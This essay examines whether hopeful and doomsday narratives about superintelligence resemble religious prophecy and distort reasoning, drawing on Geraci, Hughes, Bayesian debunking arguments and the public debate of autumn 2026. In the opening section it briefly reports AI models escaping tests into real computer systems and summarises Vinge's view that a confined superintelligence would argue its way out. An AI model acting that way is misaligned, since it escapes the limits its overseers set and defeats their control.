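# Catastrophe and salvation narratives about advanced AI, and whether they distort reasoning

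## What salvation and catastrophe narratives are, and how to judge reasoning about them

People who write about advanced artificial intelligence often tell one of two stories. In a salvation narrative, the technology frees humanity from its basic ills, sometimes including death. In a catastrophe narrative, or doom narrative, it destroys humanity or permanently disempowers it. Critics hold that both stories are structured like religious prophecy and that they distort the judgment of the people who tell them. Others answer that a story's structure is not evidence of whether it is true.

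### Why some researchers expect superintelligence

Both stories start from superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans at almost every intellectual task. The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic argument for expecting it in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine better than people at every such activity would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design better ones still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The argument assumes that people can build the first such machine, and that each gain in intelligence leads to enough further gain to keep the process going. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, later treated the second assumption as an open problem about growth rates. Researchers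 inside AI companies now also cite the speed of recent progress. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) quotes Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from the AI company Anthropic, as expecting systems that can "hack anything" and "revolutionize any field overnight".

The fear is that people could not control such a machine. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) argued that it would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He thought locking it up would not work for long, because a prisoner who thought a million times faster than the jailers would, over years of its own time, find some "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. He also argued that building in strict rules would make the machine less capable than an unrestricted rival, which competition would favour. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic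 disclosed within about a week of each other that models of theirs had escaped from tests and got into real computer systems, as Fortune reported. These incidents give the fear some support because they show that current models sometimes cross the limits their makers set, but they are much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do.

Hopeful predictions depend on the same capability. If intelligence cures diseases and makes people richer, far more of it should do far more of both, and some enthusiasts see death as a technical problem. Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early. So the hopeful and the fearful agree on how powerful the technology will be and differ mainly on whether it will do what people want. Someone who doubts that superintelligence is coming has a reason to doubt both stories.

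### Narrative, forecast and prophecy

A narrative is a sequence of events that leads to an ending. One ending of *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, is a catastrophe narrative that contains a salvation narrative. In that ending, as Pinker (2026) recounts in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a superintelligent AI first provides cures for most diseases and ends poverty, then kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in 2030.

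A forecast is a claim about the future whose holder states what would count against it and revises it on evidence. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, quotes one from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris. In November 2026, Shlegeris gave a "maybe 20%" chance that problems with misaligned AI (AI whose aims differ from its makers') would stop people from going about life normally within a year. The claim has a date, a rough probability and an outcome that most people could recognise. Because it also covers wars and other collateral damage that humanity would survive, it differs from a P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or the permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

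People treat a claim as prophecy when they believe it on authority or reinterpret it to keep it from being proven wrong. The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in 1999 that by 2019 there would be no clear distinction between humans and computers. An admirer who insisted in 2020 that the distinction had vanished without people noticing would have been treating the prediction as prophecy, whatever Kurzweil himself thought of it. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, in *What Ancient Prophets and AI Have In Common*, uses the word more broadly. She considers predictions educated guesses at best and often "power plays in disguise", so she puts a tech executive's forecast in the same category as a court astrologer's. The narrower sense is more useful here because it allows for forecasts that deserve belief.

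Scholars of religion also use the term millennialism for belief in a coming total transformation of the world, whether gradual or through catastrophe. CenSAMM's *Millenarianism, Millennialism, Chiliasm, and Millenarism* (2021), an entry in a reference work on apocalyptic movements, describes several types identified by the religion scholar Catherine Wessinger. Catastrophic millennialists expect the present order to perish so that a better one can replace it, while progressive millennialists work to remove suffering step by step. Avertive millennialists believe people can still escape the great catastrophe if they respond rightly. Another entry in the same work, CDAMM's *Artificial Intelligence and Technological Millenarianism*, defines technological millenarianism as the belief that innovations will bring either a new golden age or the destruction of the human race. This definition is slightly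 broader than the older one, since most catastrophic millennialists expect destruction to lead to something better, at least for the faithful, whereas stories in which AI kills everyone usually end there.

### A standard for reasoning about the future

Three tests apply to hopeful and fearful claims alike: calibration, response to evidence, and equal treatment of welcome and unwelcome conclusions.

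A person is calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so about one in five of the things they call 20 percent likely should occur. Judging someone's calibration takes many forecasts, because a single result is usually weak evidence. Suppose the year passes without the event that Shlegeris gave a 20 percent chance and a sceptic gave 1 percent. Shlegeris gave that outcome a probability of 0.80 and the sceptic gave it 0.99, so it favours the sceptic by only about 1.24 to 1. Forecasts of extinction are even harder to test, because nobody would be left to score a correct one. Calibration therefore has to be judged on nearer claims, such as the date by which AI will manage some task, and it is uncertain how far skill at those carries over to forecasting extinction.

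How far evidence should move a belief can also be calculated. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is its probability if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Multiplying the old odds by that ratio gives the new odds. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent holds odds of 1 to 9. Evidence three times as probable if catastrophe is coming as if it is not should move those odds to 3 to 9, or 25 percent. Evidence equally probable either way should not change the odds, however frightening or thrilling it is. A probability of zero never changes, because any multiple of zero is zero. According to Gizmodo, Good gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from new data.

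Equal treatment means asking for equally strong evidence whether or not one likes the conclusion. A founder raising money may like the salvation narrative, a campaigner may need the catastrophe narrative, and a critic of the technology companies may like the conclusion that both are advertising. One check is to reverse the conclusion and see whether the argument still persuades. If a financial motive discredits an executive's warning that AI could kill everyone, it also discredits the same executive's promise that AI will cure cancer.

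Unlike weather forecasts, forecasts about society can affect the outcome. Véliz points out that social predictions tend to "bend reality toward them" by changing what people expect. But a warning can also lead people to prevent the disaster it predicts, which makes the warning look mistaken. An honest forecaster therefore states beforehand what will happen if people act and what will happen if they do not, because a condition added only after the disaster fails to occur is an excuse.

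Four marks show that someone is treating a claim as prophecy:

1. The claim cannot fail. No date, measurement or event would count against it. Vinge's essay contains a claim that can fail and one that cannot. Vinge would be "surprised" if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030, and the year 2031 could embarrass that sentence. Vinge also wrote that if the technological singularity, the point at which superhuman minds take over progress, "can happen, it will". No delay could refute that, since it would show only that the time had not come or that the thing was impossible all along.
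2. The holder does not revise it. Years of relevant evidence arrive, and the date and the confidence stay where they were.
3. The holder explains its failures away. The event happened invisibly, or it is merely late, and confidence does not drop. Moving a date is not in itself a fault, because honest forecasters who miss also move their dates. They trust the method behind the missed date less afterwards, and they say what would count as the next miss.
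4. The claim rests on who said it. Nobody can check everything, and an expert's track record is real evidence. The trouble begins when the speaker's standing takes the place of both record and argument. Rejecting a claim because of who made it is the same mistake in reverse.

These marks have roots in the philosophy of science and the study of religion. The philosopher Karl Popper used the possibility of refutation to separate science from everything else. CenSAMM reproduces the biblical scholar Dale Allison's list of recurring features of millenarian movements, which includes authoritative mediation of the message and the interpretation of disappointed expectations. All four marks concern how a person holds a claim. They don't establish whether the claim is true, since believers in a true claim can show all four and a scrupulous forecast can turn out false.

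### From Good to the autumn of 2026

Good's 1965 paper already contained both the salvation and the catastrophe narrative. Good wrote of a "deus ex machina" that man would construct in his own image, and called the first ultraintelligent machine the last invention people need ever make, "provided that the machine is docile enough" to explain how to control it. Later writers often quote the promise without the proviso. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, which did not happen. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in 1988 that the whole universe would become one extended thinking entity. Decades earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of an approaching "singularity" in human history. In the 1993 essay, Vinge used the word for the arrival of superhuman intelligence, predicted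 when it would happen and listed human extinction among the possible results. Kurzweil put the singularity at about 2045 and, according to CDAMM, made it the turning point in a six-stage history of the cosmos. The religion scholar Robert Geraci and James Hughes, of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, have compared this kind of writing with millennial religion. Meanwhile, the emphasis was shifting towards danger. Yudkowsky founded what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on keeping superintelligence safe, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the problem to a wide readership with *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom set aside the grander claims about a singularity and kept Good's narrower idea of an intelligence explosion.

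By 2023 the heads of AI companies were publicly expressing this fear. Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) announced a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The public argument of autumn 2026 began on September 8, when Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned, warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Coxon's posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Stanciuc's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans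 within a decade above 10 percent. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence, and within days Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk were urging a slowdown.

The critics who answered made different charges. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, called the warnings "millenarian narratives" and a convenient way to avoid talking about the harm AI already does. That complaint about attention could be fair even if the risk were real. Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, objected that people accept the story because they assume that those who build the technology must know best. At a British debate described in The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026), Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, asked why people keep picturing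 AI's future as either salvation or annihilation. Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, replied that describing a danger in religious language does not make it less real.

### What each kind of evidence can answer

Neither Singler's question nor Croft's reply settles how likely a catastrophe is, or whether the stories make people worse at judging that likelihood. Several kinds of evidence can help, each with a different question.

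| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer |
|---|---|
| Comparison of texts | Do writings about AI share plots, images and promises with apocalyptic religion? |
| Philosophical argument | If they do, should the resemblance lower anyone's confidence in a forecast? |
| Histories of failed prophecy | What did groups do when a predicted end did not come? |
| Scored forecasts | How often have hopeful and fearful predictions about AI come true, and how well calibrated were the people who made them? |
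| Psychological experiments | Do people misjudge catastrophic risks, and does the way someone presents a risk change their judgment? |
| Surveys | What do experts and the public expect from AI, and which other beliefs go with those expectations? |
| Observation of communities | How do people in AI safety groups and AI companies come to their views, and how do they treat dissent? |
| Experiments on AI models | Do stories about dangerous or benevolent AI change the behaviour of models that learn from them? |

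## What comparisons of AI writing with apocalyptic religion have found

Several scholars have compared writing about AI with religious writing. The fullest comparison began with *Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008), which compares popular books by roboticists and inventors with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Geraci found that they share a plot: the present world is painful, a great change is close, and afterwards people live forever in better bodies. This plot fits the hopeful books he studied well, most of which came out between 1988 and 2005, but it fits the warnings of the 2020s much less well, since nobody is saved in them.

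### Four features of Apocalyptic AI

Geraci's 2008 article identified three elements of early apocalypticism: alienation from the world as it is, desire for a heavenly new world, and the remaking of human beings in purified bodies so that they can live there. He expanded the article into a 2010 book, also called *Apocalyptic AI*, for which he interviewed roboticists, AI researchers and users of the virtual world Second Life. The book's definition adds a dualistic view of the world. His ancient sources include 1 Enoch, 4 Ezra and the Book of Revelation. His main modern sources are Hans Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) and *Robot* (1999), and Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999) and *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Geraci gives the passages he relies on in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010).

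In the ancient texts, good and evil are at war, and the faithful suffer because evil seems to be winning. Geraci finds a similar conflict between mind and body in Moravec and Kurzweil, who value the mind and see the body as holding it back because people learn slowly, forget quickly and die after a few decades of thinking. Moravec called the "wanton loss of knowledge and function" the worst aspect of personal death. This is the loosest of the four matches. Complaining about poor memory and early death is very different from believing in a cosmic war, and many people with no apocalyptic expectations would make the same complaint. Geraci also points out in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity* that most ancient believers objected to their own sinful bodies, not to bodies in general.

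The coming transformation fits the comparison better. Ancient writers believed that God had already planned the defeat of evil and would soon carry it out. In Moravec and Kurzweil, evolution and technology take over God's role, and nothing can stop them. Kurzweil treated Moore's Law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, as one case of a general law under which ordered systems grow exponentially. But the books also differ most from scripture on this point, because they offer measurements. Geraci argued in *Engineering Prophecies* (2018) that the religious parallels are a reason to question how likely godlike machines are, but he conceded that a chart of computing progress is a more promising basis for prediction than a religious vision.

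The saved in the ancient texts also receive new bodies, which are glorified and angelic. Moravec and Kurzweil expected people to upload their minds by copying the pattern of a brain into a machine that would run it as software. The machine might at first be a robot, but Kurzweil thought a virtual body "will do just fine" in a virtual environment. Both also expected the dead to return. They thought future minds with enough computing power could simulate a dead person so closely that the copy would be as good as the original, since a person's identity lies in a pattern. Resurrection is the strongest evidence in Geraci's comparison, because ordinary forecasts about technology do not include it. Not every author he read went so far. Kevin Warwick expected people to add computers to their brains and keep their bodies.

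The perfected realm is cyberspace, where uploaded minds learn whatever they like and never die. Moravec expected even wickedness to fade, because antisocial software "would sell poorly" and manufacturers would stop making it. Machine minds would eventually spread through the universe and turn it into an enormous computer. In Kurzweil's words, "dumb" matter would become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence".

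The resemblance to religion is in the books themselves and was not invented by hostile readers. Kurzweil described the work as a "spiritual quest" and wrote of the need for a new religion. *The Singularity Is Near* includes a joke picture of Kurzweil holding a sign like those street prophets carry in cartoons.

Geraci used Japan as a contrasting case. When Japanese factories installed their first industrial robots, Shinto priests often performed rites over them, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood. Neither the rites nor Mori's claim involves escaping the body. Geraci concluded that a society's religious background affects its stories about robots and that the Western story is only one of those possible. The contrast is suggestive, but Japan and the West differ in many ways besides religion, and Geraci chose the examples on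 both sides. Ali objected in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"* that an account based on religion alone misses how race and religion work together in these stories.

### Types of millennialism and four biases

In *Millennial Tendencies in Response to Apocalyptic Threats*, a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, edited by Bostrom and Cirkovic, James Hughes (2008) asked how expectations of this kind might distort judgment. He began with three positions from Christian theology, which differ over what people must do to bring about the perfected age. Premillennialists expect everything to get worse until a redeemer arrives, and they generally think people cannot change when that happens. Amillennialists believe the perfected age has already begun, in a church or a movement, however bad the world still looks. Postmillennialists believe people have to build the perfected age themselves.

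Hughes found secular versions of all three among Marxists. Some waited for capitalism to collapse under its own laws, some admired Stalin's Soviet Union as a paradise already achieved, and some relied on a revolutionary party to lead the workers to one. AI writing is harder to sort into these types. CDAMM suggests that the hopeful story about AI is postmillennial, because in it people create the golden age through gradual work. Hughes observed that most believers in the singularity say that no war or ban could stop technological progress, which sounds more like premillennial fatalism.

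Hughes listed the biases separately from the three types. Utopian optimism leads people to underestimate risks, and apocalyptic pessimism leads them to overestimate risks. Fatalism is the belief that nothing anyone does can change the outcome. Messianism is the belief that one person, group or project has a unique role in securing the good ending. Hughes argued that all four make people undervalue ordinary politics. He also warned that people who divide the world into friends and enemies of the cause may turn to violence.

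His example of an optimist is Kurzweil, and his example of a pessimist is Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems who in 2000 called on the world to give up certain lines of work in genetics, robotics and nanotechnology. The two agreed about which technologies were coming and roughly when. In 2005 they jointly condemned the publication of the genome of the 1918 influenza virus, which they thought could help someone make a weapon, and called for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against new viruses. If Kurzweil was biased towards hope and Joy towards fear, they still recommended the same precautions.

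Hughes relied on historical cases, not measurements, and in some of those cases millennial anxiety did good. In the late 1990s, many people feared that computers that stored years as two digits would fail at the start of 2000. Some of the alarm was openly apocalyptic, and it helped push governments and companies into repairs costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Many analysts believe the repairs prevented serious failures, though the value of so much spending is still disputed. Hughes also thought that great fear was the right response to the Cuban missile crisis and that humanity would be helpless against some cosmic disasters. Calling an estimate biased therefore requires evidence, separate from his list, that the estimate is too high or too low.

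### Claims about ancestry

Writing about AI may resemble apocalyptic religious writing because it descends from it, or because both deal with death and the future. The historian David Noble argued for descent in *The Religion of Technology*, a book from the late 1990s. He traced the idea that practical crafts could help recover the perfection Adam had lost, from some European monks in the ninth century to the space programme, genetic engineering and AI. Hughes, who also thought the millennial impulse was ancient, called the book "somewhat overwrought". A history like Noble's can establish that many earlier engineers had religious motives, but showing that a present-day programmer inherited them would require tracing how the ideas reached that programmer.

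In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres gave a more recent account of where narratives about advanced AI come from. The acronym covers seven overlapping movements: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Broadly, the first four look to technology to carry humanity past its biological limits and into space. Rationalism here refers to the community that formed around Yudkowsky's writings on clear thinking. Effective altruists try to do as much good as possible with limited resources, and longtermists give great weight to people who may live in the far future. Gebru and Torres argue that these movements have roots in twentieth-century eugenics, share a vision of utopia, and together drive the race to build AI that matches the full range of human abilities. On this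 view, enthusiasts and doomsayers belong to one tradition, and both divert attention from people harmed by existing AI systems.

Part of this history is well supported. Beard and Torres write in *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* that the first wave of research on existential risk rested on an explicitly transhumanist and techno-utopian worldview, and that the second grew out of longtermism. CDAMM adds that eugenicists were among the first to propose improving human beings by technical means, and that the scholar John Bozeman has called eugenics a millennial movement. But the fear of extinction has other sources. Beard and Torres trace the idea that humanity might die out from natural causes to artists and scientists of the late nineteenth century.

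Hughes and Eli Sennesh replied to an earlier version of the thesis in a 2023 essay. They objected that the label, much like a conspiracy theory, turns a loose collection of people who often disagree into a single hidden ideology, and that it neglects left-wing futurists. People in the bundle do disagree about superintelligence, with some wanting to build it fast and others wanting governments to forbid it. Their shared ancestry explains their common vocabulary better than it explains this disagreement. It also does little to explain the fears of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who developed them after long careers in mainstream AI research.

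### Hopeful and fearful texts side by side

The Economist's *The Singularity is Nigh!* describes both Kurzweil's hope and Yudkowsky's fear in religious terms, as a "Rapture" and a "day of judgment". Beth Singler made the same pairing after observing people as well as reading their work. At a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain with about sixty participants, Singler heard a speaker urge the audience to end suffering through technology. When Singler suggested to members of the group that their search for one ultimate rule of goodness sounded like talk about God, they strongly denied it.

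Singler's example of despair comes from LessWrong, the online forum that Yudkowsky founded. A user there argued in 2010 that a future superintelligence might punish everyone who had known it was possible and had not helped to create it. Yudkowsky banned the subject, saying that the post had psychologically harmed some readers. In Singler's account, both hope and despair begin in anxiety and lead to calls for action. The LessWrong story closely resembles the doctrine of hell, as some forum members noticed. But it comes from a single thread in 2010, and recent extinction warnings contain no such threat.

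Four better-known texts make a fairer test. Three are hopeful: *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) by the investor Marc Andreessen, *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and *The Gentle Singularity* (2025) by Sam Altman of OpenAI. The fearful text is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Here is how they compare with the older books on Geraci's four features.

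| Text | Divided world | Coming transformation | New bodies | Perfected realm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec and Kurzweil | Mind against body | Unstoppable, within decades | Uploaded minds, the dead restored | A universe that thinks |
| Andreessen | Builders against the fearful | Under way, and a duty to pursue | None | Growth, cures, a patient AI tutor for every child |
| Amodei | Democracies against autocracies | Possibly soon, with many brakes on it | Lives perhaps twice as long | Far less disease and poverty |
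| Altman | None | Already begun, and gradual | Brain–computer links for those who want them | Abundant intelligence and energy |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | None among people | Fatal if anyone builds superintelligence | None | None |

Andreessen's essay "Why AI Will Save the World" comes closest to preaching. He promises good news and describes a moral obligation "to ourselves, to our children and to the future" to build AI, a line that *Prophetic memory* (Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh, 2026) cites. He also dismisses people who warn of extinction as a millenarian cult, but he doesn't apply the religious comparison to his own essay.

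Amodei's claims are about as large. He thinks AI could compress fifty to a hundred years of progress in biology into five or ten. But he lists what would slow this down, such as the time experiments take, and warns against treating technological goals in religious terms. His claim can also be proven wrong, because it covers a set period that starts when sufficiently powerful AI exists. Altman makes both testable and untestable claims. People can check whether systems capable of new insights arrived in 2026 and robots that do useful work in the physical world in 2027, as he expected, but no event could refute his announcement that humanity has already passed the point of no return.

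Yudkowsky and Soares open their chapters with parables, a form with obvious religious precedents. They are nearly certain that a superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone, but they decline to say when. They argue that an outcome can be easier to foresee than its timing, just as we know that an ice cube in hot water will melt without knowing where each molecule will go. The reasoning is sound for ice, but applied to AI it removes the most convenient way of proving them wrong, which is to wait for a predicted date to pass. The only remaining test is to build a superintelligence with present methods and see whether anyone survives.

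Lagerkvist and colleagues extended the comparison to biblical prophets. They read posts, interviews, books and press reports featuring prominent figures in AI debates, and argued that these speakers draw, mostly without knowing it, on a shared cultural memory of how the prophets behaved. Their most persuasive example compares the historian Yuval Noah Harari's warning that AI might turn the universe into "a realm of utter darkness" with Jeremiah's vision of heavens that had no light.

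Other examples are much weaker. In 2022 Altman told an interviewer that language models would soon give Google's search engine its first serious challenge. Lagerkvist and colleagues treat this as prophetic "seeing". They concede that the phrasing is commonplace but argue that the speaker's standing makes it prophetic. Yet it was a business forecast that later events would show to be right or wrong. They also note that Harari denies being a prophet, and respond that the prophet Amos denied it too. If accepting the title and refusing it both count as signs of a prophet, neither response helps distinguish prophets from other people.

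### Where the parallel fails

Geraci considers a happy ending essential to an apocalypse. He describes believers as fundamentally optimistic and calls a film in which the world simply ends "eschatological" rather than apocalyptic. By that definition, the book by Yudkowsky and Soares is not apocalyptic either. Hughes found few faiths that foretell an end without redemption. Even Ragnarok, the Norse destruction of gods and men, leaves a few survivors and a new earth. He thought that belief in an unredeemed end became truly popular only in more secular times, as nuclear weapons were followed by one new threat after another. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) also separates the older Christian movements from modern fears of technology, although it finds the psychological effects on believers remarkably similar. Today's AI warnings may therefore most closely resemble warnings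 about nuclear war, which was a real danger.

The warnings also have no elect, the group God saves. Moravec's story has something like one, since people who merge with the machines may go out to the stars, while an entity that fails to keep up "is likely to be eaten". In Yudkowsky and Soares's account, people who believe the warning die along with those who laughed at it. A critic who says people accept this story because it comforts them has to explain what is comforting about it.

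Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, fits the fears into a six-stage plot with a happy ending: a flawed world, a prophecy, a time of trial, a threat to human survival, a rescue and a utopia. Engineers perform the rescue by making superintelligence share human values. This plot describes some people rather well, including company heads who warn of extinction while building the technology, and it contains the trust in a few saviours that Hughes called messianism. It does not describe people who want nobody to build superintelligence. Thelot combines the threat that pessimists fear with the happy ending that enthusiasts expect, then infers that the warnings deserve less concern from policymakers, but that inference needs a separate argument.

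Most people who warn about AI want to prevent the disaster. Premillennialists think the timetable is beyond human control, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban, and the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction wanted the risk to be a global priority. Some religious believers also think catastrophe can be averted, and Wessinger calls them avertive millennialists. Lagerkvist and colleagues observe that biblical prophets offered hope even when predicting ruin, because their warnings implied that people might still escape. A critic can therefore still compare AI warnings to Jeremiah's prophecies, even if the comparison with Revelation fails.

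### Chosen quotations and missing controls

The method's main weakness is that critics can choose which parts of scripture to compare with a modern warning. Scripture contains fixed disasters and avoidable ones, as well as prophets who accept the role and prophets who refuse it, so a critic can find a match for almost any warning. The modern quotations are selected too. Lagerkvist and colleagues began with people prominent in the press in 2023, searched for AI together with terms such as "apocalypse", "doomsday scenarios" and "end times", and followed leads from there. They say they did not aim for a comprehensive analysis. A search for apocalyptic terms will find apocalyptic texts even if such language is rare in writing about AI as a whole.

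None of these scholars applied the same reading to a matched set of warnings on other subjects. Thelot's six stages would also fit a government pandemic plan in which hospitals are unprepared, experts warn, hardship spreads, millions may die, a vaccine arrives, and a better health system follows. If eight in ten prophetic texts and eight in ten sober warnings followed this pattern, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and finding the pattern in a text would give no reason to class it with prophecy. If only one in ten sober warnings followed it, the ratio would be 8, and the pattern would be considerable evidence that a text belonged with prophecy. Nobody has counted how often the pattern appears in each group. Resurrection of the dead is probably more useful than danger followed by rescue for telling prophecy from sober warnings.

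A stronger study would select texts about AI at random and mix them with writing on climate, pandemics, nuclear war and new consumer products. Readers who did not know the study's purpose would then check each text for features the researchers had chosen in advance.

These comparisons do not show whether the religious style persuades anyone. Geraci documented the attention Kurzweil received, including a *Rolling Stone* profile in 2009 and a film about him that the Tribeca Film Festival chose as one of 24 from more than 2,200 submissions. But the profile's author did not share Kurzweil's views, and people can buy a ticket to the film without adopting them. Lagerkvist and colleagues write that apocalyptic stories seem to attract investment and make AI less frightening, but they measured neither effect. To find out whether the wording changes what people believe, researchers have to show different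 wordings to different people and compare their answers.

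## Whether a resemblance to religion counts against a forecast

Even if the parallels Geraci found between AI writing and ancient apocalypses were complete, and historians could trace every warning about superintelligence to a Christian source, that would not settle whether a superintelligence would kill anyone. The resemblance matters only if people would have given the same warnings had there been no danger. In that case a listener should learn less from the warnings, and can calculate how much less with simple arithmetic.

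### When the origin of a belief matters

Someone who rejects a claim because of where it came from, without examining the reasons for it, commits the genetic fallacy. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* gives the example of Karl Marx, whose views on alienation some people have attributed to hidradenitis suppurativa, an agonising skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if they are right, the disease does not count against his views, and a critic would still have to find flaws in the reasons Marx gave. According to the paper, writers slide into the fallacy by proposing a surprising cause for a view, coming to treat the proposal as established, and concluding that they have discredited the view.

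A belief's origin can still matter. A debunking argument is an argument that a belief is unsupported because its cause would have produced it whether or not it was true. In the same way, a thermometer stuck at 30 degrees will be right on some hot days, but its reading is no reason to think that today is one of them, because it would show 30 at any temperature.

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 5 percent chance that advanced AI threatens human survival, before hearing what anyone in the field thinks. This is the listener's prior. Suppose also that researchers are 90 percent likely to issue warnings if the danger is real and 30 percent likely if it is not. Out of 1,000 possible worlds that match the prior, 50 are dangerous and 950 are safe. Researchers issue warnings in 45 of the dangerous worlds and 285 of the safe ones. A listener who hears warnings is therefore in one of these 330 worlds,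 45 of which are dangerous, and should raise the probability to about 14 percent.

Now suppose that Western culture has such a strong habit of apocalyptic storytelling that warnings are 80 percent likely even where there is no danger. Warnings then occur in 760 of the safe worlds, and only 45 of the 805 worlds with warnings are dangerous, or about 6 percent. The habit might also make warnings more common in the dangerous worlds, but the share would still be about 6 percent even if all the dangerous worlds had warnings.

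A complete debunking, which shows that the warnings are equally likely whether or not the danger is real, would return the listener to 5 percent and no lower. Concluding that the warnings are false because people would have given them anyway requires further evidence against the danger. Debunking the warnings also doesn't affect direct evidence. If a laboratory test gave a result four times as probable in a dangerous world as in a safe one, a listener who ignored all the warnings should still go from 5 percent to about 17 percent.

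The 80 percent figure is invented, and a critic who relies on a similar figure has to defend it. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* explains why this is difficult for moral beliefs. If people hold a belief partly because they recognised good reasons for it, evolution and culture alone don't fully explain it, just as they wouldn't fully explain competent mathematical beliefs. Many people who fear superintelligence know Good's argument that machines could design better machines, so a debunker has to show that religious habit persuaded them and that the argument did not. One test would be whether researchers raised in other religious traditions end up less worried after studying the same arguments.

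Shared habits of thought also make agreement among many people weaker evidence. If a listener thinks the danger has a 5 percent chance of being real, two warnings, each three times as probable if it is real as if it is not, would raise that estimate to 32 percent, provided the people giving them reached their views independently. If one person merely copied the other, the second warning would add nothing, and the estimate would rise only to 14 percent. The many signatures on the 2023 statement about extinction therefore count as separate pieces of evidence only to the extent that the signatories worked the matter out independently. If the listener's initial estimate came from films about killer robots, it also needs to be reworked, and the new estimate could be higher or lower.

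### Promises and dismissals

The argument works the same way against hopeful claims. People fear death, and investors reward optimism, so technology executives might promise that AI will end most disease whether or not it will. With the same invented figures, a listener who gives the claim a 5 percent chance before hearing the promise should give it about 6 percent afterward, not 14. Direct evidence is again unaffected, since a good clinical trial is equally strong evidence that a drug works even if the founder who announced it uses religious language.

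People also have motives for dismissing both stories, such as a wish for life to go on as before. *Apocalypse Now?* (2016), a paper that estimates the risk of global catastrophe, describes refusal to believe in extinction as motivated reasoning and suggests that no hypothesis could be less desirable. If that wish makes people dismiss the danger even when it is real, their dismissals are weaker evidence, just as the warnings were.

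| What the listener hears | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it is not | Belief in the danger, starting from 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings that track the danger | 90% | 30% | 14% |
| Warnings that storytelling makes common anyway | 90% | 80% | 6% |
| Dismissals that track the danger | 30% | 90% | 2% |
| Dismissals that wishful thinking makes common anyway | 80% | 90% | 4% |

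In the autumn of 2026 Ball complained that journalists had hardly questioned where Coxon's and Hubinger's claims came from, and wrote that the real counter-argument concerns "the framing", not the numbers or probabilities. Ball argued that the industry took advantage of a long history of stories about intelligent machines and cultivated a myth of super-smart men whose creations ordinary people cannot understand. If so, Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent deserves less deference than it received. But criticizing the framing does not produce a better figure, so a reader who put the risk at 5 percent before Coxon resigned could accept everything Ball wrote about the industry and keep the same estimate.

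### Löwith, Blumenberg and the idea of progress

After the Second World War, German philosophers debated a much larger debunking claim. According to Moynihan's *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, Karl Löwith argued in 1949 that the modern idea of progress is a secular form of Christian eschatology, the doctrine of the last things. Löwith thought this made the idea illegitimate, because the modern age was supposed to rest on its own reasoning but had borrowed its central belief. The charge appealed to post-war readers partly because it seemed to explain why godless philosophies had led to persecutions like those of the religions they replaced.

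If Löwith was right about the history, he showed that many people would have believed in progress even without good evidence for it. Some versions of the belief do have good evidence. For example, researchers can check whether fewer children die now than two centuries ago by counting deaths, and the influence of Christian theology on those researchers does not change how many children died.

Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that Löwith also had the history wrong. He argued that the idea of progress grew up when the apocalypse repeatedly failed to arrive, and so was not a stolen version of it. In his account, people gradually stopped seeing time as arranged by God from outside and began to see history as their own work, with discoveries and inventions that built on one another. Christianity had also taught Europeans to expect answers to very large questions, such as what history is for and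 how it will end. When the Christian answers lost credibility, people kept asking the questions and used the idea of progress to answer them. Blumenberg called this "reoccupation", meaning that a new idea fills a position an old one has left empty.

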